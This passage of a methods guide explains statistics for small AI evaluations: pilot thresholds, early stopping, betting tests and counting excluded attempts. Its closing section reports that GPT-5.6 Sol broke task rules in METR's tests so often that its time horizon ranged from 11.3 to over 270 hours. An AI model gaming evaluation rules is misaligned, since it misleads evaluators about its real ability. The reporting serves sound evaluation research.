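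But readers mostly see the projects that continued. If the main evaluation uses only new items, the false-positive rate among these projects is still 4%, because luck in the pilot doesn't affect the new items. If the team adds the pilot to the total, that luck also counts toward the final result. Requiring 32 right out of 50 would give a false-positive rate of 3.2% without a pilot rule, but the rate among projects that passed the pilot is 6.8%.

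Revising and repeating the pilot makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. If the model's true rate is 50%, each pilot uses new items, and the revisions make no real difference, there is a 91% chance that at least one of five pilots will pass. The table uses the same assumptions.

| Procedure | False positives among all projects | False positives among projects that reach the main evaluation |
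|---|---|---|
| One pilot, score from the 40 new items | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| One pilot, pooled with the 40 new items | 2.6% | 6.8% |
| Up to five pilots, score from the 40 new items | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Up to five pilots, passing pilot pooled with the 40 new items | 6.2% | 6.8% |

If a team gets five attempts at the pilot, the pilot no longer works as a filter. Some revisions, such as fixing a broken answer parser, do raise the system's true success rate. But a score can easily rise from 5 to 6 correct by chance after someone rewords the prompt, and with only ten items the team can't distinguish that from a real improvement. The team needs evidence beyond the new score that the repair worked, such as a log showing that the parser had discarded correct answers.

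Basing the final score only on new items protects it from all of this, provided the items really are new and nobody adjusts the scoring later. Seetahul and colleagues draw on a 2018 analysis by Simonsohn and colleagues that distinguishes two bad practices. In "pilot-dropping", researchers abandon pilots with unpromising results and continue with the others. In "pilot-hacking", they try several analyses on the pilot until one gives a small p-value, then collect more data and run that analysis on the pilot and new data combined. In the simulations, pilot-hacking was far more effective than pilot-dropping at producing significant results.

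### When to pool the pilot with the main evaluation

These calculations lead to four rules.

- If the score played no part in the decision to continue, and nobody changed anything after the pilot, the team can pool. The pilot was simply the first ten items of the evaluation.
- If the score decided whether to continue, and the plan gave no joint rule for the two stages, the team should set the pilot aside.
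- If the plan did include a joint rule, as Simon's design does, the team can pool for the purpose of that test. The pooled percentage will still be too high on average among projects that continued, so the report should also give the score on the later items alone.
- If the team changed the prompt, scorer, harness or items after looking at the pilot, it should set the pilot aside whatever the score was, and keep those ten items out of the main evaluation as well.

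Discarding a fifth of the data makes a score only slightly less precise. For a score of 70%, the 95% margin is about 13 percentage points with 50 items and 14 with 40. The expected bias from pooling is also small, at 3 points for a model at 50% and 1 point for a model at 70%. A team that has already pooled its data can repair most of the harm by publishing the two scores separately.

### Thresholds that nobody had tried out

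Several researchers set formal thresholds, often called gates, for experiments in 2026 and published the results. The most instructive failure was Zhu and Zhang's. They wanted to use a language model as an observer that reads part of a worked solution and predicts whether the final answer will be right. Before using the observer for research, they required its readings to be consistent. In their first campaign, the rank correlation between its repeated rankings of four solutions had to be at least 0.90, but the median was 0.40. In the second, they repeated 100 identical requests a day later. At least 99 had to return the same ranking of ten candidates, but only 78 did.

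Zhu and Zhang accepted both failures and never reached their scientific question, although the two campaigns had involved nearly 53,000 requests. They could easily have avoided the second failure by changing how they measured agreement. Agreement in that campaign would have been 95% if they had counted only the top-ranked candidate, and 98.6% if they had counted pairs of candidates. They also kept the 22 changed rankings in the denominator.

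Zhu and Zhang's honesty about the result is admirable, but, as they say, they chose the thresholds badly. They set both without first measuring the quantities involved. In the first campaign, only 16% of tasks had a mixture of right and wrong solutions, so the observer's scores for the four solutions were often almost identical and tiny fluctuations changed their order. More data would not have helped, since a simulated version with 748,000 requests failed in all 500 trials. In the second campaign, later tests showed that identical requests agreed only about 80% of the time even within one day, so the 99% threshold was unreachable from the start. The pilot that revealed this cost three yuan. Zhu and Zhang now advise measuring the noise, then simulating the threshold before fixing it.

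A team can also set a reasonable threshold and later fall below it without noticing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) registered a plan to test 23 models and required at least 80% power (the chance of detecting the effect under study). The researchers tested only 12, which cut the power for their first hypothesis from 97.5% to 73%. They discovered this only after the final analysis had shown no effect, and they declared that result uninformative. Anyone who shrinks an evaluation after the pilot should recalculate whatever the threshold was based on.

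### Can three repeats support a three-sigma rule?

Lu (2026), in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, used a rule that sounds much stricter than 6 out of 10. The project tested whether ideas from solid-state physics could make language models smaller. A pilot passed only if its effect exceeded the noise by three standard deviations across at least three repeats with different random seeds.

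In a bell curve, chance produces a result at least three standard deviations above the mean about once in 740 tries. With three repeats in each group, however, the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from three values, and the 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from about half the observed figure to six times it. Lu converts the three-sigma rule into a t-statistic (the difference divided by its estimated standard error) of at least 4.5. For groups this small, chance alone exceeds 4.5 between 0.5% and 2.3% of the time, depending on how similar the spread is in the two groups. Matching a true three-sigma standard would take a t-statistic of between 6.6 and 19. Lu's rule is still stricter than the usual 5% threshold, but chance results pass it between 4 and 17 times as often as they would pass a true three-sigma test.

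Like repeated attempts at the same items, repeats with new seeds also say nothing about other models or texts.

Even so, 17 of the 18 concluded studies in Lu's project came out negative. The rules for abandoning an idea were deliberately broader than the reverse of the rule for passing. The prediction for one pilot was a value between 0.55 and 0.75, and the idea was to be abandoned if the value fell below 0.30. The measured value was 0.054, and three repeats are plenty to establish a miss of that size.

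Another of Lu's pilots shows that a threshold set in advance does not protect against a faulty measurement. The plan was to drop the idea if a certain curve fitted the model's attention pattern best, or if the proposed shortcut raised the model's prediction error (its perplexity) by 5% or more. Lu first reported that the curve fitted best in 15 of 16 cases. On average, though, 84% of the positions in the data turned out to be meaningless padding, and without them the curve fitted best in only 4. The decision to drop the idea still stood because the shortcut had also raised perplexity by 96%.

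### After a missed threshold

A threshold has little value if the team can always find a reason to continue after missing it. A miss doesn't have to end the research, but the team should choose the next step before seeing the score.

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogEEGAgent*, built an AI agent that analyses recordings of brain activity. In an early pilot, the agent released 33 results, but only 13 passed a check of numerical accuracy with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰. The plan called for a "No-Go", and Hou and colleagues kept the pilot on record but excluded it from all their positive findings. They could easily have argued that such tiny differences didn't matter and loosened the tolerance. A later version passed with a stricter tolerance of 10⁻¹².

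Before that version, two attempts crashed before producing any scientific result. Hou and colleagues changed only identifiers, random seeds and connecting code, then ran the study again. This is also revising and repeating, but it is harmless because there were no scores to influence the changes.

In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) tried to make a very small language model use information that it holds internally but ignores. The project missed three thresholds in a row. The first required a usable measurement in at least 25 of 50 simulated problems, and Xun got 11. The second required a similarity score of 0.7 between two kinds of internal representation, and the scores were below 0.07. The third required a detector to work on unfamiliar problems, and in the worst case it did worse than guessing.

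Xun had written down in advance what would follow each failure, and the failures led to a different experiment, which located the information the model was not using. Attempts to make the model use it then missed their own thresholds. Three failures followed by a success would be suspicious if all four tests had addressed the same question, but they addressed different questions and Xun reported them all, so the gates worked as a decision tree.

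Bogdan's pilot is a harder case. One of its four criteria required unanswerable questions to score higher than the controls on a composite measure, based partly on how much a model's answers vary between repeats. They scored lower (0.37 against 0.40). Bogdan called the result inconclusive and blamed the criterion. On one unanswerable question, the model correctly replied all 15 times that nobody could determine the answer, and this consistency lowered the score. Its answers to the multiplication questions varied, which raised the controls' score.

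Both explanations are plausible, and under the plan a failure here would lead to a revised measure. But Bogdan looked for the explanations after seeing the score, and the conditions for launching the full study did not include a second pilot that met the revised criterion. Another criterion required the automatic counter of reasoning steps to agree with human coders. The pilot compared it with a language model instead, and Bogdan recorded a "partial pass". The pilot therefore met two of its four criteria as written. One of those two required only that at least one of eight unanswerable questions show the predicted pattern. If each question had a 20% chance of showing it by luck, at least one would do so 83% of the time.

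Bogdan logged the amendment as a deviation and went on to the full study, which collected 7,875 responses. As predicted, accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell by about 17 percentage points when models reasoned at length. The main test grouped questions by category instead of by the score that had failed in the pilot, so the missed criterion does little to weaken the finding. The pilot was useful for debugging but not for deciding whether to proceed, because it is hard to see what result would have stopped the project.

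The opposite mistake is to make the pilot too hard to pass. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of how language models turn written theories into programs, set 27 criteria for its main result. All of them had to hold for two pipelines and two stages, which made 108 checks. If each check had an independent 99% chance of passing, all 108 would pass about a third of the time. One stage failed on a single criterion, a counter meant to confirm that every sample had taken only one attempt, although all 320 samples were valid. This counted as a scientific failure, even though the study's rules had a separate category for faults in execution. A team that sets several thresholds should decide which failures can stop the project and which only require a repair.

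### How often researchers report their pilots

Readers can seldom check any of this, because most pilots go unreported. Much of the recent work on this problem comes from the Pilot Reporting Task Force, a group of psychologists founded by researchers who study child development. *A call for greater transparency in piloting*, by Handley-Miner, Bochynska and colleagues, reports that most of the 135 psychology researchers in the group's survey said they piloted at least 80% of their studies. Most also said they rarely reported the details in their publications, according to the International Congress of Infant Studies' *Making pilots public and improving developmental science*.

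The survey doesn't show how many pilots go unreported. Handley-Miner and colleagues warn that people who already care about piloting may have been more likely to respond, and that many published studies may never have had a pilot. No comparable count seems to exist for AI evaluations. Unreported pilots are probably common there, since a pilot on a language model can take only minutes.

Some of what is lost is practical knowledge. The infancy researchers give the example of learning that 20 half-minute videos are too many for ten-month-olds, but that 15 work well if they have sound effects throughout. This knowledge stays within one laboratory, so others repeat the mistake. Evaluators learn similar things, such as which answer formats a model fails to follow or how long a time limit must be to avoid distorting its score.

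Unreported pilots can also hide how researchers chose their materials. Handley-Miner and colleagues imagine a study of how short videos affect mood, in which the researchers try out many videos and keep those with the strongest effects. The finding may replicate with the same videos and still exaggerate how much short videos affect mood in general. A team that pilots 30 items and keeps the 10 on which its new model beats the old one has the same problem, and rerunning the models on those items won't reveal it.

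Seetahul and colleagues, who belong to the same circle, distinguish fragile from opportunistic use of pilots. Fragile use means treating a small, noisy result as reliable, as the team would if it planned its main evaluation around a pilot score of 7 out of 10. Opportunistic use means running or analysing pilots until something favourable turns up, then presenting the final version as the original plan. The team would be doing this if it repeated the pilot until the score reached 6 and didn't report the earlier attempts. A larger pilot fixes the first problem, but to fix the second the team has to list every version it tried.

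Handley-Miner and colleagues want research communities to write simple templates, journals to issue guidelines, and authors to acknowledge their pilots and share the materials. The researchers who study infants suggest starting with one sentence in the methods section and a link to the details. They expect resistance because journals have limited space, pilots are hard to summarise, and researchers fear criticism of what they did. So far, the proposals rest on argument and one survey. No one has shown that reporting pilots makes later studies more accurate, but adding one sentence takes so little effort that the lack of evidence hardly matters.

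### Do thresholds get in the way of exploration?

Early work on an evaluation is mostly tinkering. People change the prompt, discover that the model misreads a table, rewrite half the items and try again. If each of these steps needed a threshold and a written justification, teams would tinker less and their evaluations would be worse. A threshold set too early can also force a team to either abandon a sound project or break its own rule. Seetahul and colleagues, who share some of this worry, argue that pilots serve too many purposes for a strict definition to be feasible or useful.

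They propose a single boundary instead. Researchers can explore as they like until they use a pilot to justify a substantive choice in the main study. The pilot then becomes part of the evidence, and they should report it. This resolves most of the objection. Zhu and Zhang's experience resolves the rest, because their trouble came from fixing thresholds before they had explored enough to know what was achievable.

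A team can adjust its procedure freely on development items that it will never score. Once the procedure is settled, and before the last pilot, the team writes down what result it needs and what it will do if the result falls just short. It then runs that pilot once on items the model has not seen. If the team can't name a result that would change its plans, it doesn't need a threshold and should just check that the harness works and run the 40 items.

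## Can an evaluation be stopped early or extended once results are coming in?

The team can usually see the score while the 40 items run. It might stop after 20 items to save money if the model has 15 right, or add ten items to get a clearer result if the model finishes one answer short of the target. In both cases the number of items depends on the score, and ordinary p-values and confidence intervals assume that it doesn't. Some methods allow for this, but the team has to choose one before the first answer arrives.

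### What repeated looks do to the error rate

Suppose the model's true rate is exactly 50%. After every ten items, the team tests whether the model beats 50%, and it stops at the first significant result. The running score drifts up and down by chance, so each test is another opportunity to find it unusually high. If the team stops then, it won't see the score fall back.

In 1969 the statistician Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated how repeatedly testing for significance as results come in affects the false-positive rate of a two-sided test at the 5% level. The rate rises to about 8% with two tests, 13% with four and 19% with ten. With no limit on the number of tests, a significant result is certain eventually, even if there is no real difference.

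For 40 right-or-wrong items and a one-sided exact test, the figures are:

| Items finished | Right answers needed | False positives at this look alone | False positives so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| 30 | 20 | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| 40 | 26 | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Checking the results four times instead of once nearly doubles the error rate, from 4.0% to 7.4%. With a two-sided test, the rate rises from 3.8% to 9.1%. Both of the higher rates are below the classical 13% because the number of correct items is always a whole number, which makes each separate test stricter than 5%.

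Some Bayesians reply that the reason for stopping is irrelevant because the updated distribution depends only on the data and the starting assumption, a principle Pilditch (2026) invokes in *Knowing When to Stop*. The principle is correct, but it doesn't control how often a team makes false claims. Suppose the team starts with all rates equally plausible and stops at the first of the four looks where the probability of a rate above 50% reaches 95%. A model whose true rate is exactly 50% will then pass about 12% of the time.

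As with the pilot, stopping only for poor results can't raise the false-positive rate, so the team can end the run once the model has 15 wrong answers and can no longer reach 26 correct ones.

### Planned looks

Clinical trials have long used group-sequential designs, which divide the permitted error among a few planned looks at the results. The team chooses the timing of the looks and the total error in advance, then calculates a threshold for each look that is stricter than a single final test would need. It stops the evaluation the first time the model meets a threshold, and otherwise continues to the end.

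The two best-known designs date from the 1970s. Pocock's is equally strict at every look. For four looks, a null of 50% and a total one-sided error of 5%, the number of right answers after n items must be at least

n/2 + 2.07 × √n/2

O'Brien and Fleming's design is very strict at early looks and close to an ordinary test at the last one. Here the requirement is n/2 + 5.5 at every look, so the evaluation cannot stop after ten items, when the requirement would be 10.5.

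| Rule | Right answers needed after 10, 20, 30 and 40 | False positives | Passes if true rate is 70% | Average items used at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | only at 40: 26 | 4.0% | 81% | 40 |
| Four uncorrected tests | 9, 15, 20, 26 | 7.4% | 84% | 27 |
| Pocock | 9, 15, 21, 27 | 4.6% | 76% | 28 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | none, 16, 21, 26 | 4.8% | 82% | 32 |

The O'Brien-Fleming rule is the better choice for this team. It needs eight fewer items on average and loses no power, because the single test at the end had a false-positive rate of only 4.0% when 5% was allowed, and the early looks use most of the remaining percentage point.

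### A test that allows stopping at any moment

Anytime-valid tests don't require a schedule for checking the results. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, describe these tests as a bet against the null hypothesis. The bettor starts with one unit of wealth, stakes part of it on each new result, and rejects the null if the wealth grows large enough.

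The team's null hypothesis is a true rate of 50%, and its alternative is 70%. The evidence starts at 1. Each right answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each wrong one by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the true rate is 50%, the average multiplier is 1. Because the evidence also can't go below zero, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality. The team can therefore check after every answer, stop as soon as the evidence reaches 20, and keep its false-positive rate at or below 5%.

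With 28 right and 12 wrong, the evidence is

1.4²⁸ × 0.6¹² ≈ 27

and the team can reject 50%. With 27 right it would be only 11.5. Nine right answers at the start would also have been enough, since 1.4⁹ is 20.7.

Over 40 items, this test produces false positives 2.9% of the time. If the true rate is 70%, it reaches 20 in 67% of runs and uses 29 items on average. That is worse than either planned design, but in exchange the team can check the results at any time and continue past item 40.

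**The alternative must be chosen in advance.** If the team could pick whichever alternative best fitted the answers so far, five right answers in a row would be enough. They fit a rate of 100% best, so each would double the evidence, bringing it to 32. Choosing this way pushes the false-positive rate past 5% by item 21, and it keeps climbing. A method may adjust its bets as answers come in, but each bet must be set before the answer it applies to is seen. A badly chosen alternative doesn't inflate the false-positive rate, but it can waste items. If the alternative is 70% and the model's true rate is 60%, the evidence tends not to build up, however many items the model answers.

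**Items should come in random order.** Suppose the model gets easy items right 80% of the time and hard ones 20% of the time, so its overall rate on 20 of each is 50%. If the easy items come first, it will typically get 16 of those 20 right. That puts the evidence at 28, and the team would stop before reaching the hard items.

Shuffling doesn't make related items independent. In *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, a test of whether models can read stock-price charts, Wang (2026) recommends betting on the score of each group of related items instead of on each item. If the team's 40 items were five questions on each of eight documents, the team would have eight bets instead of 40.

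### The score at the moment of stopping

A run that stops because its results are good tends to overstate the true rate. Under the team's betting rule, no run can stop within the 40 items with a score below 70%. If the true rate is 70%, the runs that stop by then have an average score of 79%. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating models on part of a large pool, also warns that an estimate that is right on average at a fixed stopping point may not be when the stopping point is chosen from the data.

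The ordinary interval fails for the same reason. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has a 95% probability of containing the true rate in every interval. One simple version compares the likelihood of the results under each possible rate with their average likelihood under all rates from 0 to 100%, and keeps the rates for which the average is less than 20 times as high. For 28 of 40, this gives 46% to 88%, compared with 55% to 82% for the Wilson interval.

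The wider interval includes 50%, which the betting test rejected. The whole bet in that test was on 70%, which happened to be a good choice. When the bet is spread over all alternatives, the evidence against 50% is only 4.8. A team that wants both a verdict and an estimate should report the test result and the interval, and say which alternative it bet on.

### Does flexibility have to cost power?

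Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, argue that a test can allow early stopping without losing power at the planned sample size. In their example with 100 observations, an ordinary test detects the effect 91% of the time. A betting test of the kind above detects it 79% of the time, and only 47% if the alternative has to be estimated as the data come in.

A team can keep the ordinary test and track its progress by calculating, at each point, how likely the final test is to reject the null if the null is true. For example, the test might need 26 right answers out of 40 to reject a null of 50% accuracy. After 20 right answers in 30, a model with 50% accuracy would reach 26 with probability 0.38. After item 40, the probability is 1 if the ordinary test rejects the null and 0 if it doesn't, so waiting until then to decide gives the same power as the ordinary test.

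Checking the value early keeps the test valid but doesn't guarantee an early verdict. A value of 0.38 isn't a rejection, because the value must reach 1. On the team's items that happens only with the 26th right answer, which usually saves only a few items. But Koning and van Meer show that a value below 1 can serve as the significance level for a follow-up test on new data. The team could stop after 20 of the 30 items and run a different test on new items at the 38% level, and the whole procedure would keep its original error rate.

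Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, use the same probability to stop a test early. Their procedure rejects the null hypothesis once the probability passes a high threshold, and compensates by making the final test slightly stricter. In their typical examples, it saves 20% to 25% of the sample when there is a real effect and lowers power by about half a percentage point. In one comparison, the ordinary test had 90% power, theirs had 91% with 2% more data, and a betting test had 44%.

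With 40 items, the team can't make its final test only slightly stricter, because requiring 27 right answers instead of 26 cuts the error rate from 4.0% to 1.9%. The O'Brien-Fleming rule gives much the same result here.

### Savings in evaluations of language models

Recent papers report large savings from stopping early, nearly all on evaluations far bigger than 40 items. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's method to the records of 206 models that handle images and text, on about 14,400 examples. Stopping once a model's score was known to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the work. Comparisons between models more than two points apart usually saved at least 60%, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full set. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of efficient evaluation, also says that close models may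 require almost the whole benchmark. Arviv and colleagues first checked the results after 600 examples and then after every 100 more, so a 40-item evaluation would end before the first check.

*CELEUS* used 54% to 62% fewer scored items than a standard betting method on three benchmarks, but those had between 68,000 and 128,000 items. To generalise beyond its pool of items, it adds a margin of √(ln(2/0.025)/2N), where N is the pool size. This margin is under one point for those benchmarks, but for a pool of 40 it is 23 points in each direction, even after the model has answered every item. *CELEUS* also tested an earlier method that learned how to group items from the same answers it used for its intervals. Those intervals missed the true value 16% of the time instead of 5%.

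Pilditch, at the UK AI Security Institute, stops an evaluation when its estimate is precise enough, whatever the estimate's value. In nine settings, nearly all with 200 items and ten attempts at each, his software would have skipped 57% to 97% of attempts and changed the average score by less than a point. Much of that saving comes from skipping repeated attempts, which a team making one attempt per item can't do. Pilditch expects smaller designs to save less, and in one simulation his 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. For dangerous capabilities, the software sensibly treats the interval as five times wider than it is when measured success is below 1%, so that a rare success has more time to appear.

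Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, found that methods that update after each item can declare a false winner when items depend on one another, or when each model is better on different items. Their method can update after each complete run of the benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it settled 41 of 45 comparisons between ten models after two runs. The method determines only which model is better on those problems, not on new ones.

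Zhou and colleagues' approach is more promising where human marking is the main cost. Their method tests whether an updated model is better, worse or about the same, and uses a second language model's predictions to choose which answers people should mark. It needed fewer human labels than the alternatives on two datasets. However, in simulations with 500 questions, Hsu and Shekhar found that picking the next question at random was often competitive with more elaborate rules.

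None of these studies tested a set of a few dozen items. By the calculations above, a team with 40 items can expect to save about ten when the model is clearly good and almost none when it isn't. That saving is worthwhile if each item is a day-long agent task or needs an expert to mark it. If the items cost pennies, the team should run all 40 and check the results only once, at the end.

### When something else ends the run

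Suppose the provider withdraws the model after 30 items, with 21 right. If the withdrawal had nothing to do with the score and the items came in random order, the ordinary methods apply to the smaller sample. The score is 70%, with a Wilson interval of 52% to 83% and a one-sided p-value of 0.02. If the team had instead been watching the score and chose to stop there, that p-value is invalid. Under the betting plan, the evidence would be 11.8, short of the required 20.

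Outages and spending limits can bias the score, even though they seem unrelated to it. When items run in parallel, the quick ones finish first, so an outage removes the slow ones, which are often the hard ones. A run reaches its spending limit sooner if the model struggles and generates more text. In either case, the finished items are probably easier than the rest.

The report should give:

- the planned and completed numbers of items, and how the team ordered them
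- what ended the run, when, and whether anyone who could have stopped it had seen the scores
- the result on the completed items, with an interval that fits the reason for stopping
- the range still possible on the full set (here 21 to 31 of 40, or 53% to 78%).

If an outage interrupts the evaluation, the team can resume with the remaining items, provided the model version and settings are unchanged. If the model is withdrawn partway through, the team shouldn't finish the set on its successor, because the combined result wouldn't describe either model.

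### Items added after a near miss

Suppose the model gets 25 of 40 items right when the plan required 26. The team writes ten more items and sets a new threshold of 32 out of 50. The model then needs at least 7 of the 10 new items, and a model with a true rate of 50% would get that many right 17% of the time.

If the team always extends exactly once after a miss, its overall false-positive rate rises only from 4.0% to 5.1%. The greater danger is that a team willing to add ten items may then add ten more. A reader who sees only "32 of 50" can't tell how many times the team extended the evaluation, or how many times it would have done so if it had kept missing.

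Whether the team may extend the evaluation depends on the original plan. If the plan was to use the betting test, the team may continue. After 27 right answers out of 40, the evidence is 11.5, and two more right answers bring it to 22.6. After 25 out of 40, the evidence is 2.1, and the model would need seven more right answers in a row to pass. The team can't switch to this test after missing an ordinary threshold, because that would give the model a second chance to pass. Koning and van Meer's method doesn't allow an extension in that case either, because a planned test that has run to its end and failed has an evidence value of 0, so there is no evidence to carry forward.

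A team that extends an evaluation without having planned to should report the original result first and label the rest as exploratory: "The model got 25 of 40 items right and missed the threshold of 26. The team then wrote 10 more items, and the model got 7 of them right, for a total of 32 of 50." If the claim matters, the team can treat all 50 items as preparation, fix a new threshold and test the model on new items.

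## Which items and attempts may be left out of the score?

Removing items can change a result as easily as adding them. Suppose the team reads the 12 items its model failed, decides six were ambiguous, and drops those six. The score rises from 28 of 40 (70%) to 28 of 34 (82%), although the model's answers are the same.

The six items may be ambiguous, but the team looked for ambiguity only among the failures. Someone who picked six of the 40 items without regard to the results would pick six failures about once in 4,000 tries. That comparison is somewhat unfair because ambiguity makes failure more likely, but even a model that got ambiguous items right half the time would fail all six only once in 64 tries.

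### Did the model cause the loss?

An exclusion does little harm if the model had no influence on it. If a server fails before the harness sends an item, the remaining items are still a fair sample, though a smaller one. But if the model refuses to answer, runs out of time, breaks the rules or writes something the scorer can't read, its behaviour caused the loss, and the lost items are probably harder than the rest.

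Leaving timeouts out of the score can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model gets 28 of 40 items right and 6 wrong, and runs out of time on the other 6. A second model gets 30 right and 10 wrong. The first model wins by 82% to 75% if the team drops the timeouts, but the second wins by 75% to 70% if the team counts them as wrong.

Clinical researchers handle a similar problem with intention-to-treat analysis, which still counts patients who stop taking a drug in the group that was meant to take it, because people often stop for reasons connected with the drug. Zhu and Wang (2026) apply the idea to language models in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, a protocol for studying how the language of a question and the language in which a model reasons affect accuracy and cost. The study starts from 240 puzzles in eight languages, which three models would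 attempt under various conditions in 47,520 runs.

Zhu and Wang may resend a request once if the network or the host machine fails before the software begins to examine the request's content, for example to check its length. The failure must demonstrably have had nothing to do with the content, and both attempts stay on record. Once the software begins that examination, anything other than a correct answer counts as a failure, including a prompt that is too long, a rejection by a content filter, a timeout, a malformed answer, a crash or a cancellation by an operator. Crashes and cancellations also trigger a review.

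Crashes count against the model, even though another program may have used up the memory, because a very long answer can also use it up. The same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so if the researchers dropped the runs that hit a limit, they would lose part of the effect they want to measure. The word "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to exclude an attempt.

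In a technical trial of 40 requests, none ended in an infrastructure error, so there was nothing to rerun. The software could parse only 31 of the responses, and the study's rules count an unreadable answer as a failure. A small team should likewise expect the model's output to have contributed to most of its doubtful cases.

The table adapts these rules to the running example. Its treatment of rule-breaking follows METR's usual practice.

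| What happened | How to count it | New attempt? |
|---|---|---|
| The server failed before the model received the item | Missing | One, with both attempts on record |
| A length limit or content filter rejected the item | Failure | No |
| The model refused | Failure, with refusals also listed separately | No |
| The model ran out of time or tokens, or crashed partway | Failure | No |
| The scorer could not read the answer | Failure, unless the scorer is at fault | No, but a repaired scorer re-marks every answer |
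| The model broke the rules | Failure, with the other treatments alongside | No |

Refusals need to be counted separately because their meaning depends on what the evaluation is for. To someone choosing a product, a refusal is as useless as a wrong answer. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, so a safety team would learn almost nothing about that ability from a score of 0 out of 40 if the model refused all 40 items.

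Unreadable answers often result from a flaw in the scorer. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives an extreme case from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The standard software has a strict and a flexible method for extracting a final answer. The strict method found no valid answer in 617 of a small model's 1,000 responses, largely because the model put a dollar sign before the number. Another extractor marked 336 of those 617 as correct. The reported score for the same 1,000 responses was 23% with the strict method and 57% with the flexible one. Dropping the 617 would have given a score of 232 out of 383, or 61%. The right remedy was to fix the scorer and rescore every response, which requires no new attempts.

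### What a second attempt is worth

Rerunning failed items favours the model, as dropping them does, though it seems fairer. The model from the earlier example always passes 20 of the 40 items, always fails 4 and passes the other 16 half the time, so its expected score is 28. If the team suspects a glitch and reruns only the 12 failures, about 8 of them will be items that the model passes half the time, and it will pass about 4 of those on the second try. Its score rises to about 32 of 40 (80%) even if there was no glitch.

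If there really was a glitch, the team should rerun every attempt it could have affected, whether or not the attempt succeeded. If nobody can tell which attempts those were, the team should repeat the whole run, use the new score and report the old one too.

### Putting the denominators side by side

When some items have no usable result, the range of possible scores is easy to calculate. If the team planned N items, lost m of them and saw s successes among the rest, the full score must lie between

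s/N and (s + m)/N

The width of this range is m/N, so each item missing from a set of 40 adds 2.5 percentage points of doubt. For six missing items and 28 successes, the results are:

| Treatment of the six items | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 28 of 40 (70%) | 55% to 82% |
| Leave them out | 28 of 34 (82%) | 66% to 92% |
| Count them as successes | 34 of 40 (85%) | 71% to 93% |

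Each interval assumes that its treatment of the six is correct, so a cautious reader can combine the lowest and highest limits to get a range of 55% to 93%.

If the six items were lost to a server failure, 82% is the best single estimate, and the score on all 40 could lie anywhere between the bounds. If the model failed the six and the team then called them ambiguous, the score on all 40 is known, and the team should report that score first. The 85% would be right only if the model would have solved clear versions of all six.

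The bounds are often enough to decide whether a claim holds. The team needed 26 right answers out of 40 to claim that its model beats 50%, and the model has 28 even if all six ambiguous items are counted as wrong. But a claim that the model solves four items in five would depend on how those six are scored.

Zhu and Wang apply the same reasoning to missing measurements. If a power reading is corrupt, they still count the answer and treat only the reading as missing. They then calculate the result with the missing value set to zero and to the highest level the machine could have reached, and will claim an efficiency gain only if it holds at every such extreme.

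### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation in which the treatment of some attempts mattered more than anything else. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks to find the model's time horizon. The model broke the rules of the tasks more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. METR gave the result under three treatments:

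| Treatment of rule-breaking attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. A figure of 11.3 hours puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A figure of more than 270 hours, nearly seven weeks of full-time work, would put it far ahead of both.

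Leaving the attempts out produced the least informative estimate, although it sounds like the neutral choice. A time horizon is the task length at which a curve of success rates falls to 50%, and the long tasks determine where that happens. After the exclusions, METR had no data for several of its informative long tasks. Running six attempts per task does little to prevent this, because if a model breaks the rules in 90% of its attempts at a task, all six will be excluded about half the time. With so little data on long tasks, the estimate's interval extended to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

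Any attempts still counted on such tasks may also be unusual. Perhaps the model followed the rules when it could see an honest solution and broke them when it was stuck. The honest attempts would then succeed more often than the model would if it always followed the rules.

Counting attempts that break the rules as failures is METR's standard method and the best default, because a result that breaks the rules doesn't solve the task. This measures what the model achieves within the rules when nothing forces it to follow them. It may understate what the model could do if it were forced to, since it might have been able to solve some of the failed tasks within the rules. But 11.3 hours isn't a safe lower bound on ability, because undetected rule-breaking still counts as success.

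METR said that none of the three figures robustly measured the model's capabilities. The estimate depended heavily on how well the evaluators detected rule-breaking and how they treated it, and METR believes that prompts and task wording can change how often it happens. The figure of 270 hours was also far beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably. To judge whether the model was much more capable than its rivals, METR relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

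By November 2026, METR had moved to harder tasks with checkable answers, on which public models reached up to 27 hours. Harder tasks give the curve more data at the long end, but evaluators still have to decide how to count attempts that break the rules.

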